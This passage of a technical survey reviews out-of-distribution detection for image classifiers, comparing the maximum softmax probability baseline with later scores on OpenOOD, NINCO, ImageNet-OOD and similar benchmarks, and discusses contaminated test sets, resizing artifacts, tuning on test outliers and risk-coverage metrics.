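| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Largest logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
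| RMDS | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

KNN measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the nearest training examples. RMDS measures the distance to the average features of each class, with a correction. ASH deletes most of an input's features and rescales the rest before computing the logits.

ASH was the best post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K but one of the worst on CIFAR-10. KNN did well on CIFAR-10 but scored below the MSP on ImageNet's near group. ODIN had a higher AUROC than the MSP in all of Liang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, but here it scored five points lower on the near group.

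The MSP ranked much higher on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K it was seventh of 19 post-hoc methods for near-OOD and fifteenth for far-OOD. On ImageNet-200 it was second of 20 for near-OOD and eleventh for far-OOD. After six years of work, the best post-hoc AUROC scores on ImageNet-1K were ten points above the MSP's for far-OOD but only two points above for near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

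Temperature scaling was the only post-hoc method that beat the MSP, the 2016 baseline, in both groups on all four datasets. It divides the logits by one number chosen on validation data before computing the MSP. Its lead ranged from 0.06 to 2.3 points. It is a reasonable choice for someone who has to pick a method without knowing the data.

Huang and Li's group-softmax method reached an AUROC of 72.9% on ImageNet's near group and 82.8% on the far group, below the MSP on both. It had beaten the MSP by almost eleven points in their own paper, but with a different network and mostly different test images. The version in this benchmark was also less accurate than the standard network at classifying ImageNet photographs (72.8% against 76.2%).

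### Adding familiar classes that look different

A detector can do well on far-OOD data by reacting to style. Zhang and colleagues test for this with what they call full-spectrum detection. They add pictures of familiar classes with a changed appearance to the in-distribution data, and the detector should accept them. The added pictures are ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and other damage, drawings and other artistic versions of the classes, and a new set of photographs that other researchers collected to match the original test set. For the digit reader, this would mean adding typewritten 7s to the handwritten ones and counting it as an error if the detector flags the typewritten ones.

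The MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD. Most methods lost more than ten points on near-OOD. The group-softmax method lost the least there, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%, which put it ahead of the MSP. Classifying a blurred dog as "animal" is presumably easier than naming its breed, so blur lowers the method's score less.

The classifier labels only 54% of the enlarged in-distribution set correctly, so many of the pictures that the MSP wrongly flags under these rules are ones the classifier has mislabelled. Those flags might be useful to someone who wants to avoid acting on wrong labels, for the reason Jaeger and colleagues give.

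### Where the MSP stands in 2026

OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), lists 40 methods, and its latest announcement is the launch of version 1.5 in June 2023. OpenOOD's example program for new users evaluates the MSP. More recent comparisons come from individual papers, and some of these comparisons, including the largest, still use OpenOOD's software.

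Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, asked whether a ranking of detection methods on one classifier holds for others with the same architecture. They tested 21 post-hoc methods on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The out-of-distribution data came from eight datasets, including MNIST digits, clothing pictures and synthetic images. No method was best throughout, and the results depended strongly on the combination of training recipe and method.

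Their results complicate the link between accuracy and detection that Vaze and colleagues had found. Up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe (76.2%), more accurate networks tended to detect unfamiliar inputs better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Most of the low-accuracy networks had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resist deliberately altered images, so the positive correlation may reflect that method more than accuracy in general.

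The MSP improved steeply over the rising part. Some newer scores, such as ReAct, which clips unusually strong activations, performed much worse on the more accurate networks. Krumpl and colleagues explain that aggressive training recipes, such as blending two training images into one, push the top logits of different inputs closer together and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

Some changes to training improve detection. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each picture, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in their comparison. The same training raised the MSP's AUROC by 1.5 points.

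The network's design matters at least as much as the recipe. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results for ImageNet classifiers built as vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another. These are averages over five near-OOD and far-OOD collections for one such network:

| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
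|---|---|---|
| RMDS | 87.6 | 43.4 |
| MSP | 81.0 | 63.8 |
| Energy | 72.4 | 88.5 |
| SCALE | 68.6 | 89.5 |

SCALE is closely related to ASH, which performed best on ResNet-50, but on this transformer SCALE scores more than twelve points below the MSP. Energy scores almost nine points below the MSP here, although it matched or beat the MSP on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that ASH and ReAct performed much worse on transformers while RMDS worked well on them, and suspected that researchers had tailored most post-hoc methods to older network designs.

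The MSP is therefore seldom the best choice in 2026, but which detector is better depends on the network, and several well-regarded replacements can be much worse. Researchers have begun to study how to choose a detector, and *SABRE* (2026) proposes a system that selects one under a limited budget. It lists the MSP first among scores that use the classifier's output, which it describes as the earliest and still the most cited kind of post-hoc detector. Comparisons have also grown too large to print in full. *RankOOD* (2026) uses 35 baselines, but its main text gives results only for those that reached the top five in at least one setting.

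### When the model has seen much of the web

In all these benchmarks, the classifier is expected to be trained on the in-distribution dataset. Zhang and colleagues made an exception for two models pretrained on very large image collections. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 on images without labels. They compared these models with a classifier of the same size trained only on ImageNet.

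CLIP can classify pictures without training on the classes in question. It turns the picture and each class name into lists of numbers, and the similarity between the picture's list and each name's list serves as that class's logit, so softmax and the MSP work as before. Zhang and colleagues report that CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD data, with mixed results on near-OOD data. DINOv2 can't take class names as input, so they trained a final layer for it on ImageNet. The resulting model beat the ordinary classifier in all of their detection tests.

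With CLIP, the list of class names, rather than a training set, determines which inputs are "in-distribution" and should be accepted. In an invented example, a food app uses the names "sushi", "pizza" and "ramen", and a selfie gets the logits (2, 1.5, 1). The MSP is 0.51, and the app rejects the picture. If someone adds the name "person" without retraining the network, and its logit is 8, the MSP rises to 0.995 and the app accepts the same selfie.

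CLIP has almost certainly seen selfies in training, so the selfie was never clearly out-of-distribution by Hendrycks and Gimpel's definition, which compares an input with the training data. The definition by labels still works if $\mathcal{Y}$ stands for the list of names, but the results no longer measure how a model handles something it has never encountered, which is what the protocol was originally meant to test. CLIP's strong far-OOD results could come from having learned what textures and plants look like, which is still useful in an app.

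The term is even harder to define for language models. For a small classifier trained on newsgroup posts, a sentence from Wikipedia plainly comes from another source. A general language model was probably trained on Wikipedia, and outsiders usually can't check what else was in its training data. If a customer asks a bank's assistant built on such a model for a recipe, the request is ordinary relative to the model's training text, and the model could answer it well. The request is out-of-distribution only relative to the services the bank wants to offer, which Lang and colleagues call "out-of-scope". A third possible reference point is the smaller set of examples used to teach the model to follow instructions. A request in an unusual format might be far from those examples even if its subject is common on the web. A claim that a language model fails "out of distribution" is therefore unclear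 unless the writer specifies the reference point.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, even a complete record of the training data wouldn't settle what counts as out-of-distribution. The program's choices determine what it sees, so its data change as it learns. If a delivery robot learns to avoid a corridor, that corridor may become out-of-distribution even though the building hasn't changed. The effects of actions can also change. On a wet floor, each camera image and each command to the wheels might look normal, but the commands move the robot differently than they did in training. A detector that scores single images, as nearly all the methods above do, can't detect this. A definition of "out-of-distribution" here has to specify whether the observations, the effects of actions or the rewards have changed, and over what period.

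## What the benchmark numbers do and do not show

On ImageNet's near-OOD data, the best post-hoc score beats the MSP by about two points of AUROC, but faults in the test images can shift a result by far more. Some critics argue that even a flawless test of this kind would measure the wrong thing.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar data

An OOD test set for ImageNet should show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked twelve such sets by eye. They looked at 400 random pictures from each, ignored the unclear ones, and counted how many showed an object from an ImageNet class. These are some of the results:

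| OOD test set | Pictures showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places, as selected by Huang and Li | 59.5% |
| Species (photographs of plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| the dropped ImageNet classes used by Bendale and Boult | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants, as selected by Huang and Li | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap was visible in the class names. Huang and Li's 50 scene classes include hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Removing such classes wouldn't eliminate the overlap, because other pictures happen to include an object from an ImageNet class. A photograph filed under "table knife" may also show a plate, and one filed under "striped" may show a zebra.

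Because some Places pictures show ImageNet objects, even a perfect detector would have a high FPR95 on Places. If it accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs, it should also accept about 95% of these Places pictures, so its FPR95 would be around 57%. In Huang and Li's test, the MSP had an FPR95 of 81.4% on Places, but up to 70% of the pictures counted as mistakes may have been ones it was right to accept.

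Contamination also penalizes good detectors more than bad ones. One test photograph shows a flying fox, which is a bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, so its confidence was high, and this counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low, and this counted as a success. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average of the nearest class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from Species, FPR95 fell by 33.2 points for this detector and by 25.6 points for the MSP, so the contaminated test had understated the Mahalanobis detector's lead.

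Their replacement, NINCO, has 64 classes of pictures. They inspected every picture themselves and dropped any that were ambiguous. They also recommend reporting results for each class, because an average can hide total failures. Their best detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, often classifying them as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, classifying them as bagels. They added 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black ones, and proposed that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. On one network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP accepted none.

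The older collections are still usable after cleaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues published cleaned samples of eleven of them, and these led to much the same overall conclusions as NINCO.

The problem hasn't gone away, though. OpenOOD's version 1.5 still uses a slightly smaller version of SSB-hard alongside NINCO. If 41.6% of SSB-hard is indistinguishable from ImageNet, and a perfect detector separates the rest, the highest possible AUROC is

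$$0.584 \times 100 + 0.416 \times 50 \approx 79\%.$$

This is only a rough upper limit, since a familiar object in the background may not make a picture look familiar overall. But it offers another explanation for why the near-OOD scores are so close together, besides the one Zhang and colleagues gave.

### Images that a few lines of arithmetic can detect

The shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet pictures that Liang and colleagues made for ODIN became standard OOD data for CIFAR classifiers. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that the shrinking had gone wrong and left artificial noise in the images. To find out how much this mattered, they wrote a detector that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

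$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2,$$

and flags an image if the total is far from the average for the training images. A smooth row of pixels such as 10, 12, 11 adds $4 + 1 = 5$ to the total, while a noisy row such as 10, 30, 5 adds $400 + 625 = 1025$.

They also made new versions of both collections with a correct resizing operation. This table compares the AUROC of the smoothness detector with that of the MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which they tested on the same data:

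| OOD data | Smoothness only | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, faulty resizing | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet pictures, faulty resizing | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| LSUN, correct resizing | 44.1 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet pictures, correct resizing | 52.8 | 87.4 |
| SVHN house numbers | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 |

The arithmetic beat a trained classifier on the faulty images but did no better than chance on the corrected ones. The MSP lost only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on the ImageNet images, so it had barely relied on the noise. Other methods had relied on it more. One that learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated fell from 89.2% to 77.7% on LSUN. The corrected collections also contain different photographs, which may explain some of these changes.

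The SVHN score can also be misleading, though not because of resizing. House numbers differ so much from CIFAR photographs in smoothness that a detector can reach 86% without recognizing anything in the picture.

Text datasets can also differ in superficial ways that affect the score, such as length. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) tested a language model's log-probability as a score, with long IMDB film reviews as the in-distribution data and texts of one or two sentences as OOD. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its words, so it falls as the text gets longer. The in-distribution reviews therefore got the lowest scores, and the AUROC was close to zero. If the model had been trained on the short texts instead, the same effect of length would presumably have produced a nearly perfect AUROC.

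### New classes or new styles?

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to build a test that a detector couldn't pass by reacting to style. They suspected that even hand-picked sets such as NINCO differ from ImageNet in subtle ways, because their pictures come from other sources. They took their new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and removed doubtful ones, including violas, which are hard to tell from violins in a photograph. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

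Their set may be less clean than NINCO. They spent 20 hours choosing the classes and six hours on a final review for mislabelled images, which is about two-thirds of a second per image if one person looked at all of them. They could easily have missed an in-distribution object in the background, such as a zebra.

The table shows the average AUROC for some of the nine scores tested on 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the familiar inputs are paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, which a detector of new classes should accept.

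| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Artistic versions against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| ViM (logits and features combined) | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

ASH beat the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD, where no score beat the MSP by more than 0.9 points. All values in the last column are below 50%, which means the detectors tended to rate a painting of a familiar animal as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unfamiliar object.

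Zooming in on a photograph can sharply lower its ranking under a score, even when the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of an ostrich. The classifier labelled the original photograph correctly with almost 100% confidence, and all the scores ranked it above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. After they zoomed in, the classifier was still correct and 98% confident. The MSP still ranked the photograph above 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, but ViM ranked it above only 61.6%.

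They also ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so every AUROC should be about 50%, and on ImageNet-OOD it was. But the detectors tended to flag blurred photographs and accept noisy ones, so some of their sensitivity to image quality doesn't depend on learning.

The finding that newer scores bring no benefit probably doesn't hold for every network. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most scores based on internal features clearly beat the MSP on NINCO when the network was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. A detector that reacts to blur can also be useful for monitoring a camera, even if it is poor at detecting new classes.

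### Tuning on the test outliers

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and pixel change using images from the same collection they tested on. Someone setting up a real detector has no such images. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) calls this kind of evaluation "one-vs-one".

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed using three datasets instead of two. With MNIST digits, their test could go like this:

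1. Train a classifier on the digits.
2. Choose the detector's settings and threshold so that it separates held-out digits from one set of outliers, such as FashionMNIST's pictures of clothes.
3. Measure its accuracy on test digits and a third dataset, such as notMNIST's letters, in equal numbers.
4. Repeat this with other combinations of datasets and average the results.

They ran 308 combinations for each method. The most revealing results came from an ordinary two-class classifier trained to tell the in-distribution data from the outliers in step 2. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but on a third dataset its accuracy averaged 68%, where guessing would give 50%. ODIN was the best method on larger images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%.

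Low accuracy in this test can come from a score that separates the data poorly or from a badly chosen threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the digits score above 0.95, the clothes below 0.6, and the letters around 0.85. Any threshold from 0.6 to 0.95 separates digits from clothes. If the software picks 0.7, the detector accepts every letter and its accuracy is 50%, although the AUROC for digits against letters is 100%. The user needs both a good score and a good threshold, so Shafaei and colleagues are right to test them together, but their averages understate how well the scores separate the data.

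This objection applies to ODIN's AUROCs but not to those that Hendrycks and Gimpel published for the MSP, which has no settings to tune. Even so, tuning may not explain most of ODIN's advantage over the MSP. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared the two on 16 pairs of datasets. ODIN had the higher AUROC on 14 pairs when they tuned it with OOD images and on 14 when they used standard settings. These counts don't show how large the differences were. OpenOOD's later rules for validation data deal with most of the problem with tuning.

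### Rankings that change with the data

Tajwar and colleagues used three training datasets and seven OOD datasets, always with the same kind of network. They then repeated everything with a tenth of the training data. Without any tuning on OOD images, the scores compared as follows:

| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN better than MSP | 14 of 16 pairs | 13 of 16 |
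| Mahalanobis better than MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis better than ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is inherently better than the others. The first column alone is weak support for that. A fair coin would come up heads at least 14 times out of 16 only about once in 480 attempts, so ODIN's lead over the MSP was probably real on data like these, even allowing for the datasets the pairs share. The change from 12 wins to 3 is much stronger evidence for their conclusion. The Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, and they think a small training set is not enough for that. With little data, a distance method they designed to avoid the estimate beat Mahalanobis on 10 of the 16 pairs, but ODIN beat the new method on 13.

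They also built two small examples that show why no ranking can hold for all data. Each has two easily separated classes of points on a plane. In the first, the OOD points are far from both classes and from the boundary between them. The classifier is more confident about these points than about points from the two classes, so the MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the second, the OOD points are close to the boundary, and a few stray training points are close to them. Here the MSP gets 100% and the distance detector gets 32.5%.

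Results on real benchmarks conflict in the same way, as those for ODIN on CIFAR-10 showed. Nobody can therefore check the claim that ODIN is better than the MSP without knowing the network, the training data and the OOD data. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that researchers look for narrower problems on which one method consistently outperforms the others.

### One name for several problems

In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022), Farquhar and Gal trace part of this confusion to the term itself. They argue that defining OOD data simply as data from a different distribution may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and provide a template for researchers to state which kinds of shift they have considered.

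For a digit classifier, rough examples of the four would be blurred digits, digits from another country, letters and random noise. The classifier should read the foreign digits, and perhaps the blurred ones, but the letters should go to a clerk. A single AUROC for all four would be higher for a detector that flagged everything unusual, including the foreign digits.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported results for most out-of-distribution sources separately. Averaging over collections of sources, as later papers do, is more likely to hide differences between them. OpenOOD's near and far groups partly address this, although for ImageNet they sort the data by difficulty rather than by type of shift.

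Jaeger and colleagues go further in their own tests by varying both the type and the severity of the shift. They use ordinary test images, images corrupted at five levels of intensity, new subtypes of familiar classes, and entirely new classes. Testing at several levels suits gradual changes better than a yes-or-no label does, because it records how well a detector performs at each level and no one has to decide when a darkening photograph becomes OOD.

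### Counting every failure

Someone who relies on a classifier wants to know when its label is wrong, whatever the reason. Jaeger and colleagues therefore argue for scoring OOD inputs and misclassified ID inputs together. They use the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, starting from those with the highest scores. Risk is the share of the accepted inputs that have a wrong label. With $r(c)$ for the risk at coverage $c$,

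$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\, dc,$$

and lower values are better. A letter always counts as an error here.

Suppose a digit classifier receives these six inputs:

| Score | Input | Label | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | digit | right | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.97 | digit | right | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.92 | letter | wrong | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.90 | digit | right | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | smudged 4 | wrong | 5/6 | 2/5 |
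| 0.50 | letter | wrong | 6/6 | 3/6 |

The average of the six risks, about 0.25, is a simple estimate of the AURC. A perfect ranking would put the three correct labels first and give 0.19. The difference between a method's AURC and the best possible one, here 0.06, is the "excess" AURC. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports it as a measure of how well the scores rank inputs.

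If a better classifier reads the smudged 4 correctly but gives it the same score, the AURC falls from 0.25 to 0.19, while the AUROC for digits against letters doesn't change. Jaeger and colleagues want a measure to reflect changes in the classifier, because some detection methods alter it and the user has to use the altered version. However, the excess AURC rises from 0.06 to 0.10, because the system now accepts a letter before two correctly read digits instead of one. It helps to see both numbers, because the classifier has improved but the ranking has become worse.

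The choice of which inputs a detector should flag can reverse a comparison. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured the detection of new classes by AUROC, the largest logit beat the MSP by 0.7 points. When they also counted misclassified ImageNet photographs as inputs to flag, the MSP led by 2.8 points, 86.9% to 84.1%. Both scores ranked the new classes almost identically, but the largest logit ranked the misclassified photographs higher. Its small advantage at detecting new classes arose because these photographs were more likely to be accepted despite their wrong labels.

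None of their eight alternatives beat the MSP at detecting failures, on this data or any other they tried. They say that Jaeger and colleagues and three other groups had reached the same conclusion. Guérin and colleagues, one of those groups, warn that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors on OOD data doesn't show which one catches errors best.

AURC also has drawbacks. Like AUPR, it changes with the mixture of inputs, so the experimenter still has to decide how many letters to include. It also treats all wrong labels as equally harmful. And new-class detection has uses other than catching errors. For example, an engineer who wants to extend a digit reader to letters needs to find the letters without smudged 4s mixed in.

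### Whether the methods answer the question

Li, Lu and colleagues make a more basic objection, which is that OOD scores do not measure what users of a detector want to know, whether an input comes from a different distribution. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose, and scores based on features measure how unusual those features are. For example, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks can produce nearly the same features for some dogs as for cats, so both kinds of score can miss that the dogs come from a different distribution.

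They tried to measure how much of the problem a better score could solve. They trained a linear classifier on the features that four ImageNet networks produced for both ImageNet photographs and OOD images. This "oracle" has information that no real detector would have, yet it couldn't fully separate the harder OOD sets, including ImageNet-OOD, from ImageNet, and they call the remaining error irreducible.

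Their other experiment concerns features that are present but hard to find. They picked the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from one OOD dataset and computed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the combinations that worked for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right features requires knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

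"Irreducible" is a little too strong for the oracle's errors, because the oracle could only use a flat boundary through the features of one layer. A more flexible classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, might separate more of the images. Training on more classes can also add the missing features. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues' best ImageNet detector failed on images of fur seals, but a network trained on the classes of ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of them as fur seals.

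A score can also be useful without directly measuring whether an input is out of distribution, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though it detects particles in the air rather than fire itself. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves describe the MSP as simple, popular and highly competitive. But their objection does rule out the hope that a clever enough score computed from a classifier would work for every kind of unfamiliar input.

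*Exactness at Inference* (September 2026) gives a case in which distance from the training data is a bad guide to whether a program can answer correctly. The paper studies a function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, whose values repeat each time $u = x^2 + y^2$ increases by $2\pi$. The training data cover values of $u$ from 1 to 4.84. A test point with $u = 8$ is well outside that range, but $8 - 2\pi \approx 1.72$ is inside it, so a program that has learned the repetition can use its answer for $u \approx 1.72$.

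About 56% of the distant test points were answerable in this way. A formula learned from the data predicted them to within about $10^{-16}$. A nearest-neighbour detector rejected every distant point, answerable or not. An ensemble of six networks had large errors on both groups, and the disagreement among its members was less than a quarter of the actual error in each. The example shows that an input can be far from the training data and still be one the model can answer. It can't show how often detectors wrongly reject such inputs when they are images, because photographs don't follow a neat formula.

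### What speaks for the protocol

The critics found most of these faults by using the protocol they criticize. Tajwar and colleagues, Bitterwolf and colleagues, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky all train on one dataset, test on others and compare the results with the MSP. They could do this because the test is easy to run and everyone had agreed on its basic form. If each laboratory had used its own private set of out-of-distribution inputs, no one could have noticed that the rankings disagreed or that some of the images were noisy.

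Faulty resizing and tuning on the test outliers make results look too good, while contamination makes them look too bad. Old AUROCs may therefore be too high or too low, and no simple correction will fix them. A comparison of two scores on the same network and images is more trustworthy than either number alone, but the Species results show that contamination can distort even the gap between two scores.

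Later benchmarks have fixed several of these faults by correcting images, using separate outliers for validation, and adding familiar classes in changed styles, which a detector should accept. These fixes take away some of the original protocol's appeal, which was that the labels required no extra work. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a test set can't be both clean and difficult unless people inspect the pictures. Software could sort the pictures only if it could already detect the hard cases, and the test is supposed to help researchers find a detector that can do that.
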